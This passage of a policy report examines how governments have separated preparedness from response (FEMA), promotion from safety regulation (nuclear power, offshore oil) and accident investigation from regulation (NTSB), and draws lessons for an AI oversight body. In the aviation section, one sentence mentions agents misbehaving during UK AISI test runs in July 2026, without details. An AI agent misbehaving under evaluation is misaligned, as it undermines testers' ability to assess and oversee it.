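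James Lee Witt, President Clinton's FEMA director, had run emergency services in Arkansas and sided with the states. In November 1993 he ended the civil defence and mobilisation programmes. He replaced the National Preparedness Directorate, which had 1,019 employees, with a directorate that gave states grants and training for natural disasters. Mobile communications teams moved to disaster relief. National security coordination became an extra duty for the head of a special projects unit. Two years later, Witt reported that FEMA had 4.5 positions for preparing the nation's resources for war and endorsed the view that the need for large-scale mobilisation had "virtually vanished".

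FEMA got better at handling disasters. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's later report on Katrina, recounts the reviews. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration called Witt's appointment the greatest plus for the agency. George Mason University's Mercatus Center found a major improvement in performance and cost-effectiveness, which it attributed to a set of management changes.

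Lucie thinks too much was lost. He argues that the United States no longer has a strategy for protecting its people and defence industry during a war with a major power, nor an agency to coordinate what remains of the old programmes. There is some evidence that FEMA lost knowledge as well as staff. *Back to the Future* (Lawhon, 2024) describes how, in 2022 and 2023, planners at FEMA and the military's Northern Command revived planning for attacks by other countries. They had to collect many of the Cold War guides from former employees and the Library of Congress. Lawhon was an army officer working as a planner at FEMA at the time.

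Roberts and Lucie mostly judge different parts of the programme. Shared use preserved what a governor could use, such as operations centres, evacuation plans and communications teams. Mobilisation had no similar support in the states, because a plan for allocating industrial materials in wartime does not help in a flood. Lucie's complaint is stronger about mobilisation than about nuclear shelters, since he doubts that planning for a full nuclear exchange would be a good use of money even now.

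The law required FEMA to prepare for both war and natural disasters, but the director set priorities between them by deciding how many people worked on each. A new director could nearly close one mission without changing the statute. An AI body that used the same testers for military threats and consumer harms would face a similar risk.

### Which transfers came before Katrina

After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush proposed putting FEMA in a new Department of Homeland Security and making it responsible for all federal terrorism preparedness. Congress moved FEMA into the department but gave terrorism preparedness to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted that this office joined the department's border and transportation directorate, while FEMA joined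 a different one. From 2003, states therefore got help preparing for terrorism from one office and for natural disasters from another.

Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, widened the split between preparedness and disaster response. In September 2003 he proposed moving most grants for state and local governments from FEMA to the Office for Domestic Preparedness. He and his aides believed that FEMA should handle response and recovery, and that preparedness needed a law enforcement component in an age of terrorism. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, objected in writing, but the moves took effect in January 2004.

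Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, published a review of the department on 13 July 2005 that proposed removing FEMA's remaining preparedness functions and creating a Preparedness Directorate. *Organization and Mission of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Directorate* (Bea, 2005), written on 7 September, nine days after Katrina reached the Gulf coast, still described the change as planned for 1 October.

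| Date | Change | Preparedness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | FEMA and the Office for Domestic Preparedness join Homeland Security | Divided between terrorism and other disasters |
| January 2004 | Ridge moves most state and local grants out of FEMA | Mostly outside FEMA, which keeps some functions |
| 13 July 2005 | Chertoff announces a Preparedness Directorate | No change yet |
| 29 August 2005 | Katrina strikes the Gulf coast | No change yet |
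| 1 October 2005 | The department begins Chertoff's reorganisation | Preparedness Directorate, outside FEMA |
| 4 October 2006 | The Post-Katrina Act becomes law | Congress orders the functions reunited with FEMA |

The programmes that left FEMA included performance grants for emergency managers, grants for fire services and other first responders, money for cities' medical response systems, and Citizen Corps, a volunteer scheme.

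Katrina is therefore evidence about FEMA's loss of the grants and the earlier division between terrorism and natural disasters, but not about the Preparedness Directorate, which did not exist until a month later. FEMA had lost the grants only about twenty months before the storm. Both before and after Katrina, the separation was by function within one department, and the two chains of command met at the top.

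### Planners cut off from responders

Brown and the state emergency managers argued that planners lose knowledge when they no longer work with the people who respond. An agency learns from each disaster which procedures failed, and it can apply those lessons to the next round of training, exercises and grants. If another office runs the training, the lessons have to pass from one organisation to another, and officials may end up practising procedures that nobody uses in a real emergency. The grants also gave FEMA regular contact with state officials, who might otherwise first meet FEMA staff in an operations centre during a flood.

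Brown made these points in September 2003 and again in a 13-page memo in March 2005, so he did not invent them after the storm to excuse himself. But he was defending his agency's territory, and state managers had an interest in keeping grants with the federal office they knew best.

The best evidence for the argument is the history of the National Response Plan, which told federal agencies what to do in a disaster. The Homeland Security Act gave FEMA the job of consolidating the existing plans. According to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House select committee, the department instead gave the drafting to the Transportation Security Administration, the agency responsible for airport security, which hired a contractor. When first responders disliked the draft, the work moved to staff in the secretary's office. The finished plan created several new positions and coordinating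 groups. Emergency managers raised concerns about each of them, and during Katrina these positions and groups caused problems or struggled to work as the planners had intended.

The people who would have to carry out the plan did not control its writing, and some of the parts they disliked failed. But this is only one plan, and a plan written by FEMA might also have failed in a storm of that size.

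The grants are a less clear case. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and its officials complained that federal rules required nearly all of them to involve terrorism, though hurricanes were much more likely. Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's director of homeland security, asked for money for cheap aluminium boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods, but the federal government turned him down. States responded much as they had in the 1950s, adding a weapon of mass destruction to an exercise so they could practise an evacuation.

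The department replied that local officials were reading the rules too narrowly. Its grants in fiscal year 2004 had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment that could be used in both terrorist attacks and other disasters, including $925 million for radios and other communications. In July 2005, GAO concluded that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted from first responders applied to both. Moving the grants probably shifted attention towards terrorism, but the rules reflected a national choice after 2001, and FEMA might have had to apply similar rules.

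Chertoff told the House committee that preparedness covered prevention, protection and response, so it should draw on the Coast Guard, intelligence staff and infrastructure experts as well as FEMA. Under his plan, FEMA would be free to concentrate on response and recovery. The International Association of Fire Chiefs welcomed the plan, so first responders were not united against it.

FEMA's operators were the ones trying to plan, although Herbert Simon's warning that urgent work displaces planning is another argument for a separate directorate. FEMA had proposed the catastrophic planning programme that paid for Hurricane Pam, an exercise simulating a major hurricane striking New Orleans. It asked for $100 million for such planning in fiscal year 2004, and the department refused. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's head of response, moved money from elsewhere in his budget to plan for New Orleans, but shortages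 still delayed the work.

### What the Katrina inquiries found

*Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that the storm killed more than 1,500 people. Three official inquiries treated the separation of preparedness from response differently.

The House committee came closest to blaming the separation of preparedness from response. It reported that many emergency managers attributed FEMA's decline to the separation, the loss of experienced staff and the poor state of its response teams, and concluded that the combination had made failure "all but inevitable". It did not estimate how much each cause had contributed. It also found that FEMA's response had been, in some respects, larger than any before.

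The Senate committee listed unqualified political leaders, budget shortages, too few staff, weak response capabilities and FEMA's place inside the new Department of Homeland Security among FEMA's problems. It criticised the department for moving critical functions out of FEMA. Another chapter, *Federal Preparations*, faulted the department for failing to correct known problems with FEMA's staffing, training and tracking of supplies. The committee wanted to abolish FEMA and combine preparedness and response in a new authority within the department (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, April 2006).

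The White House drew 17 lessons and 125 recommendations from the disaster. On national preparedness, it asked for revised plans, a working operational structure that extended to the regions, and a clear process for holding officials accountable. These measures addressed poor planning, and the government could apply them with or without a separate directorate.

Some members of Congress thought the mixture of missions had done more harm. According to the findings in a 2006 congressional bill, competition between preventing terrorism and managing disasters had contributed significantly to FEMA's rapid decline. This criticizes the department's dual purpose, and would apply even if one office had handled both preparedness and response.

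### Leadership, staff and money

FEMA also had other severe weaknesses. Brown, who joined the agency in 2001, and most of his front office had little or no previous experience of emergency management. Several senior officials had come from political campaigns. In January 2005 MITRE, a non-profit consultancy, finished confidential interviews with FEMA's 11 senior executives, who complained about unqualified appointees and the number of people in temporary or acting posts. Some managers below Brown did have long careers in policing, firefighting or emergency work.

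When Katrina struck, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regions had acting directors. William Carwile, who led the federal operation in Mississippi, testified that he never had enough people. FEMA had to borrow Forest Service staff and city firefighters to fill its positions.

Its national response teams had also declined. Carwile remembered a team of about 125 hand-picked people who trained together and had their own satellite equipment. Funding ran out after 2002, the team lost its equipment, and the exercises stopped. In June 2004, FEMA's senior field officers warned Brown in a memo that the teams were not ready. The House committee found no sign that anyone had acted on the memo. The decline began before the grants moved, so the transfer cannot have started it.

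The budget is harder to judge. Brown claimed that FEMA had lost about $80 million in fiscal year 2003 and $90 million in 2004, in addition to a permanent cut to its base budget. The department's chief financial officer, Andrew Maner, disputed this, saying that much of the money had paid for start-up costs or had moved with functions transferred to other offices. He did tell Senate staff that the department had taken $25 million from FEMA's base. Brown's complaint about the budget was partly about the separation, since $28 million of the money he counted for 2004 had gone to the Office for Domestic Preparedness with the preparedness work.

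When Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, FEMA was independent and handled both preparedness and response, but it still failed. Reviewers blamed weak leadership, irregular funding and too many political appointees, as the Senate committee did after Katrina. FEMA recovered under Witt while still holding both functions. Keeping them together was not enough for a good response, and the change of leadership looks more important.

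The storms of 2004 also complicate the case against separating preparedness from response. They hit the south-eastern United States after Ridge had moved the grants, yet Dave Liebersbach, president of the National Emergency Management Association, testified in April 2005 that the response had been a success. He credited programmes from earlier years and predicted that the government would fail in a similar season five years later if it stayed on the same course. If he was right, separation does its damage slowly, as training and contacts decay. Katrina came only four months after his testimony and was far larger, so it was not a proper test of his forecast.

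The separation probably made a poor response worse, mainly by affecting the response plan and weakening ties with the states. The shortage of trained people seems to have done more damage, because it affected the operation every day and did not depend on who managed the grants. As with the move of PHEMCE's staff to BARDA, too much changed at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the structure.

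### The 2006 act and FEMA since

By July 2006 members of Congress had introduced 15 bills to reorganise emergency management. Eight would have made FEMA independent again. The other seven would have kept emergency management in Homeland Security but put preparedness and response under one directorate. Congress chose to keep FEMA in the department.

The *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006* became law on 4 October, about a year after the department began to create the Preparedness Directorate. It reunited preparedness with response in FEMA. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that the act also expanded FEMA's legal authority and set new conditions on how the agency operated. Because Congress changed the structure, powers and operating rules together, any later improvement would be weak evidence that the merger itself helped.

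Since then the department has relied on FEMA's operational staff for more than natural disasters. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government asked Homeland Security to coordinate preparations for possible attacks at home. The department had deliberately kept its central staff small, Lawhon writes, so it turned to FEMA for the planning, and FEMA built a coordinating group around one of its disaster response teams. The team considered whether the government had the right policies and whether it understood how physical and computer infrastructure depended on each other.

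FEMA still held the old civil defence powers in August 2026, but *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton et al., 2026) described them as largely dormant. The national preparedness framework that guides federal grants, training and exercises covers natural hazards, terrorism, pandemics and cyber incidents. It has no distinct planning scenario for a military attack by another country, despite the work FEMA's planners revived in 2022. Thomas and her colleagues at CNA, a non-profit research organisation, want a single federal structure, with its own leadership, to align national security, infrastructure and resilience. They also doubt that the present system could manage a very large domestic disaster. When Hurricane Helene struck six states in September 2024, each state ran its own emergency operations, and the regional and national coordination centres were not built to handle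 so many competing requests at once.

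## Nuclear power and offshore oil: regulators split from promotion

FEMA's missions competed for staff and money, but they did not work against each other. The conflict is sharper in an agency that must both promote and regulate an industry, because success at one job can mean failure at the other. When a safety official stops an oil well, for example, output falls for the colleague in charge of production. Governments have created many such agencies, and the departments that host AI bodies usually promote the AI industry too. The United States broke up its nuclear agency in 1974 and its offshore oil agency after 2010, and Japan removed nuclear safety from its industry ministry in 2012.

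### Why the measurable task wins

Critics usually blame capture when these agencies fail, but there is also an economic explanation that holds even if the officials are honest and care about safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores, which gives them a reason to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

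An invented example shows how this could work in a regulator. An official issues drilling permits and checks the safety of rigs. On a fixed salary, she likes the job enough to work 40 hours a week, split equally between the two tasks. Her employer can count permits but not the accidents she prevents, so it offers her a bonus for permits. Permit work is tiring, so she gives up one hour of safety work for every two hours of permit work she adds. Suppose an hour of permit work is worth $100 to the public and an hour of safety work $300.

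| Bonus for permits | Hours on permits | Hours on safety | Total hours | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 | $8,000 |
| Small | 28 | 16 | 44 | $7,600 |
| Large | 36 | 12 | 48 | $7,200 |

The official works longer and issues more permits, so she seems to be improving on everything her employer can see. But each increase in the bonus adds $800 worth of permit work and removes $1,200 worth of safety work. With these numbers, a bonus could be worth paying only if an hour of safety work were worth less than twice as much as an hour of permit work.

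Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this. When one person divides their time between two tasks, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward for the other should be. In an extreme case, one task can't be measured, the job is worthless without it, and every hour spent on the other task is an hour taken from it. The best contract is then a flat salary, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

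The employer can also divide the work. In the model, it should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job, with stronger rewards, and the rest in another. This is a good economic argument for a separate safety regulator, since a leasing office can have production targets if nobody in it is responsible for safety.

The model fits public agencies only loosely. Regulators are rewarded with things like bigger budgets and friendlier legislative hearings, not paid per permit. Work on one task can also make another easier. If evaluating an oilfield before a lease sale teaches officials where drilling will be dangerous, leasing work helps them regulate safety, and separating the two jobs loses that benefit.

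### The Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1954, only the federal government could develop and use nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of that year permitted and encouraged commercial uses, and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to regulate them. The commission also ran research and military programmes, which took up most of its budget and its commissioners' time.

The AEC tried for years to manage the conflict internally. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), the AEC set up a separate regulatory organisation in 1957 and made it a directorate in 1961. In 1963 the director of regulation moved from the headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to an office in Bethesda, and from 1971 he had his own operating budget. Special boards held licensing hearings and decided applications, which kept the commissioners at some distance from individual cases. By then the AEC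 had separated the two functions about as far as a single agency can, but the promoters and the regulators still answered to the same commissioners.

This did not satisfy the critics. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, a Harvard dissertation that he later turned into a book, describes mounting allegations in the 1960s and early 1970s that the AEC's regulation was too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from one. Congress acted before any such disaster happened. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and created two bodies:

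- The Energy Research and Development Administration developed nuclear and other energy technologies and managed the military uses of nuclear energy. It became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian nuclear plants, set their standards and punished violations. The president appointed its five commissioners.

The act separated promotion from oversight but left priority-setting and operations in the same body. The NRC's five commissioners set long-term policy and made final decisions on contested licences.

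### Three Mile Island and a regulator already separated

On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered the worst accident in commercial nuclear power up to that time. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission's *The Need For Change* (1979) explained that a mechanical fault had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse. If the operators had kept the emergency cooling on in the early stages, the accident would have been minor. But their training had not prepared them for a serious accident, and their procedures were confusing.

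The commissioners also thought the NRC needed to change its organisation, its practices and, above all, its attitudes. The NRC and the industry had studied dramatic equipment failures, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and paid much less attention to small faults that operators had to deal with themselves. The rules had become so complicated that people equated compliance with safety.

Promotion had not entirely disappeared either. The Kemeny Commission quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Commission found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. The NRC labelled safety problems that affected several plants "generic", and could then finish licensing an individual plant without solving them.

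The "generic" label looks like a multitask problem inside the new regulator, in which work that is harder to measure gets neglected. A fault common to twenty reactors is easier to put off than a licence application, which has a company waiting for it and a date on which the work ends. The 1974 act had taken reactor development away from the regulators, but their licensing work was still easier to count than their work on shared faults.

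GAO reached a similar conclusion a few months later, in an evaluation that the 1974 act required. It called the NRC's performance "slow, indecisive, and cautious" and, overall, complacent. The NRC had kept many of the AEC's policies and procedures, and it relied heavily on the companies to find their own defects. It sometimes reduced proposed fines to lesser penalties or deliberately kept them low. Before the accident, it had not recognised how badly areas around nuclear plants needed emergency plans.

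GAO mainly blamed weak leadership. The commissioners had set no measurable goals, and they generally let the staff decide when the agency needed a new policy and how to write it. They also hadn't settled the roles of the chairman and the executive director for operations. Four of the five commissioners agreed, to varying degrees, with the report's general thrust.

In the same evaluation, GAO considered separating priority-setting from operations. It saw that the NRC both made policy, which needed slow deliberation, and handled daily regulation, which needed firm and timely decisions on licences, inspections and penalties. One option was to keep a commission for policy and create a separate agency, under a single administrator, for the daily work. GAO thought this would use the strengths of both a commission and a single administrator. A single administrator in charge of everything would set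 goals and act faster, but nuclear policy might change abruptly with each new appointment.

GAO left the choice to Congress but recommended functional separation, a milder change, if the NRC kept its existing form. The commissioners would take control of policy, the chairman would have a stronger role, and the executive director would run all the staff's day-to-day operations. The Kemeny Commission preferred a single administrator, but Carter rejected the idea. GAO described its comparison as limited, and it had no example of a divided nuclear regulator to study.

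The accident came too soon to show what an independent nuclear regulator could achieve, because the NRC was still largely using the AEC's methods. It does show that people can carry the habits of a promotional agency into an organisation with no promotional duties.

### The 2025 order on nuclear regulation

The NRC is still a separate agency, but the government has restored part of the old promotional mission. In 2024 Congress told it to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, goes further by adding the facilitation of nuclear power to the NRC's mission, alongside reactor safety. The order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

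The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may continue operating. It enforces these deadlines by limiting the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants. It also requires the NRC to cut staff, though the teams that license new reactors may grow, and to completely revise its rules by late November 2026.

The White House argues that the NRC has been protecting people from remote risks while ignoring what they lose when nobody builds a plant. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. This comparison probably exaggerates the regulator's part in the decline, because GAO was already describing continuing plant cancellations and growing public concern about safety in 1980.

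A reactor accident draws wide attention, but few people notice the pollution from a coal plant that keeps running because a reactor was never built. A regulator that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for clean power therefore has a multitask problem in the opposite direction, toward too much caution. The order's remedy creates its own distortion, because anyone can check whether the NRC met an 18-month deadline, but the effects of a poor safety review may take decades to appear, if they ever do.

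By late November 2026 the NRC had announced several parts of the revision.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | Overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed rule |
| October | Use of evidence from Energy and Defense department reactors | Final rule |
| 3 November | Deadlines for contested licensing hearings | Final rule |
| 17 November | Narrower role for the reactor safety advisory committee | Direct final rule |

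The September overhaul (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*) came about seven months after the order's deadline for proposals. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the November hearing rule divides contested cases into three tracks by complexity. The most complex cases, which include most applications to build a commercial reactor, usually follow an 18-month schedule. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers.

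The October rule partly rejoins the two sides that Congress separated in 1974. It lets companies support a commercial application to the NRC with an earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor from the Energy Department, which absorbed the AEC's promotional half. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported objections that the change could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that applicants must meet the same safety requirements, and it added a subsection to the rule confirming this.

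Independent review needs experienced reviewers, and the NRC has been losing them faster than normal. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time employees in fiscal year 2027.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that dates from 1957, is also losing some of its duties. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose the power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman welcomed the change, saying it reflected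 the panel's mission of advising on new reactor technologies.

### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency had its own name and staff, but it answered to a minister who wanted more nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, could only advise.

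Carrigan noticed that the argument in Japan closely followed the American one over the AEC some 35 years earlier. By August 2011 the government had announced that it would merge the two safety bodies and attach the merged body to the environment ministry. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened that September with five commissioners, while the industry ministry kept energy policy.

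The authority introduced tougher standards in 2013 and made reactors meet them before restarting. In 2024 it issued its first refusal under those standards, blocking the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. A regulator inside the industry ministry would have found that decision harder. But the meltdown also changed public opinion and the law, so the move out of the ministry doesn't fully explain the stricter regulation.

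Japan has since moved one decision back to its industry ministry. In 2023 parliament transferred the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law that the ministry administers. The ministry now decides how long reactors may run, subject to the authority's continuing checks on whether ageing reactors are safe.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency in offshore operations. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected what they owed the government. The revenue programme was based mainly in Colorado, and most of the offshore programme's staff worked in the Gulf of Mexico region. Each programme had its own head, who reported to the agency's director.

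In April 2010 an explosion destroyed Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf, and killed 11 people. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. MMS already had a bad reputation. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with company staff, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026).

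About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency because its three missions conflicted. The revenue office separated in October 2010, and leasing and safety separated from each other a year later.

| Function | Until 2010 | From October 2011 | Under the order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing and environmental review | MMS | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
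| Safety and environmental enforcement | MMS | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Revenue collection | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

Salazar made the decision before the main investigations had finished, but they later supported much of his diagnosis. According to *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*, federal investigations found that MMS had become too close to the industry and that its structure put energy development ahead of safety and the environment.

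The Interior Department now gives a different account. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that recombined leasing and safety in July 2026, says the root causes of the disaster were mainly operational failures by companies and did not include the organisation of MMS. Both accounts can be true, because a company can cause a blowout that a stricter regulator would have prevented. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) made this argument in blaming both BP and MMS.

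Much changed after the disaster besides the structure. The department introduced stricter rules for controlling wells and for blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. It also made companies adopt safety management systems, used independent third parties to verify compliance and expanded its inspection capacity. In 2025 inspectors made about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures. That count does not measure how many accidents the inspectors prevented. Even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the split, because the new rules arrived in the same period.

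### Carrigan's case against the simple explanation

Carrigan accepts part of the conventional view. He compared a broad set of federal agencies using the White House budget office's scores for how well programmes met their goals, and found that regulators with other major functions performed worse. But he argues that keeping those functions together can still be better than splitting them between agencies.

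Carrigan's main reason is that conflicting goals may depend on closely connected work. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for example, both sets monetary policy and supervises banks. Critics told Congress in 2010 that it might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own policy mistakes. The Fed's chairman at the time and a former chairman replied that supervision gave it information it needed to set policy and lend in a crisis. Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice-chairman with special responsibility for it. Carrigan warns that even this kind of internal separation loses some of the benefits of close contact.

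His explanation also includes politics, since elected officials and the public influence which mission an agency favours, whatever its structure. For MMS, he examined congressional hearings, budgets, spill records and opinion polls as well as the agency's structure. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on the spill, argues more bluntly that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians and interior secretary.

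The argument is strongest against blaming revenue collection. The revenue staff mostly worked far from the drilling inspectors and under a different manager. The 2008 scandal centred on a programme in the Colorado office that took oil and gas from companies instead of cash and sold it. This was good evidence of corruption in MMS, but it doesn't help much in judging how inspectors treated a rig in the Gulf.

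It is less convincing about leasing and safety, which dealt with the same companies in the same waters. Political pressure does not replace structure as an explanation there, because structure affects how pressure reaches inspectors. If Congress judges a director by oil production and that director also runs safety, the inspectors' boss has a reason to discourage delays. The head of a separate safety bureau can at least object openly to pressure for production.

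The agency scores also have limits. Annual goals are a poor measure of protection against a disaster that may happen once in thirty years, because a safety office could meet its inspection target every year and still fail to prevent a blowout. Politicians may also give several missions to agencies that already have difficult problems, in which case the extra missions are not the whole reason for the lower scores. Carrigan's work is a good reason to doubt that MMS's combined mandate caused the disaster by itself, but it does not show that combining leasing with safety was harmless.

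### Recombining the offshore bodies

The first Trump administration considered merging the two offshore bureaus, and the second did so. It announced the plan on 3 April 2026, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July. Revenue collection stayed separate, under a different assistant secretary, to avoid conflicts of interest. If the criticism of Carrigan's argument is right, the separation that the merger ended mattered more to drilling safety than the separation of revenue collection.

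The Interior Department justifies the merger mostly on grounds of coordination and cost. It says the two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and that a single agency can consider safety at every stage from leasing to the removal of old platforms. The offshore industry's trade association told AP that overlapping agencies had understandably led to inconsistencies and delays. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the merger a handout to the oil industry that would speed up risky projects. Efficiency was not the only aim, since the order also links the merger to the administration's "energy dominance" policy.

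Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had already lost scores of staff and that the administration wanted further funding cuts, while the new agency would oversee a larger oil and gas leasing programme. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

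The existing safety rules remain in force. The new agency's director will supervise both leasing and safety, but could still separate the two functions internally by giving the inspectors their own chief and a protected budget, as the AEC did for its regulators by 1971. The order gives the director until April 2027 to settle the internal structure, including clear lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement. A report on the inspection programme is due by July 2027.

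## Accident investigation: aviation, cybersecurity and the AI incidents of 2026

The Interior Department had a stake in how people explained the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because one of its agencies had regulated the rig. American aviation avoids this conflict by separating crash investigation from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why aircraft crash and does not regulate aviation.

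The National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967 with administrative ties to the Transportation Department. Congress cut those ties in 1974, the same year it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. According to SlashGear's *What Does NTSB Stand For*, Congress reasoned that investigators might find problems with the department's own rules and should be able to report them without fear of retribution.

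### A collision the regulator helped to cause

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA's decisions were among the causes, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). A helicopter route crossed a runway approach, with at most 75 feet between helicopters and landing planes. The FAA had kept the route after a similar near miss in 2013, and in 2023 it rejected a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. Air traffic control also relied too heavily on asking helicopter pilots to avoid other aircraft.

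If the FAA had investigated the collision, its staff would have had to report that their own managers had ignored warnings. Some might have, but a report that cleared the FAA would have convinced few people. An AI body would be in the same position if agents misbehaved during its own tests, as they did in UK AISI test runs in July 2026.

### From the crash site to the probable cause

Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the board of an accident immediately and to preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board's managers then decide whether to investigate. Investigators may enter the site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses and documents, so a company cannot withhold a damaging maintenance log.

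The board investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It has fewer than 400 staff, according to *National Transportation Safety Board*, an undated reference entry. The board manages this workload partly through what it calls the party system, in which it brings in experts from organisations that know the equipment, such as the manufacturer and the airline. The FAA takes part in every aviation case.

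NTSB's *The Party System* explains the limits on these organisations. They may send people with technical knowledge, but not lawyers, and those people report to the board. They check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They can also submit proposed findings, which the board places in the public file.

The party process has a weakness, because the engineers who know most about a failed part often work for the company that made it. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the process and stating the causes of accidents more fully.

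The board's staff write a draft report that determines the probable cause. In major cases, the five board members meet in public and vote on the cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms (NTSB, 2024).

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not decide who is legally to blame. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* describes the board's investigations as fact-finding "with no adverse parties". Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, according to *National Transportation Safety Board (USA) (NTSB)*. If the event turns out to be a crime, the local police or the FBI take the lead. These rules give a company's engineers less reason to hide a mistake.

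The board tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. The Washington collision took about a year.

### Recommendations and the duty to reply

The board cannot order anyone to act on its findings, so its influence depends on its recommendations. Federal law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer each one in writing. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must give reasons for rejecting any of it.

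The acceptance rate is more than 80 per cent, according to the reference entry. This is high for a body without enforcement powers, but the rate gives a change to a training manual the same weight as a costly rule for every aircraft. It also does not measure how long the changes took.

The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. In September 2026 it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One of the disputed replies concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*).

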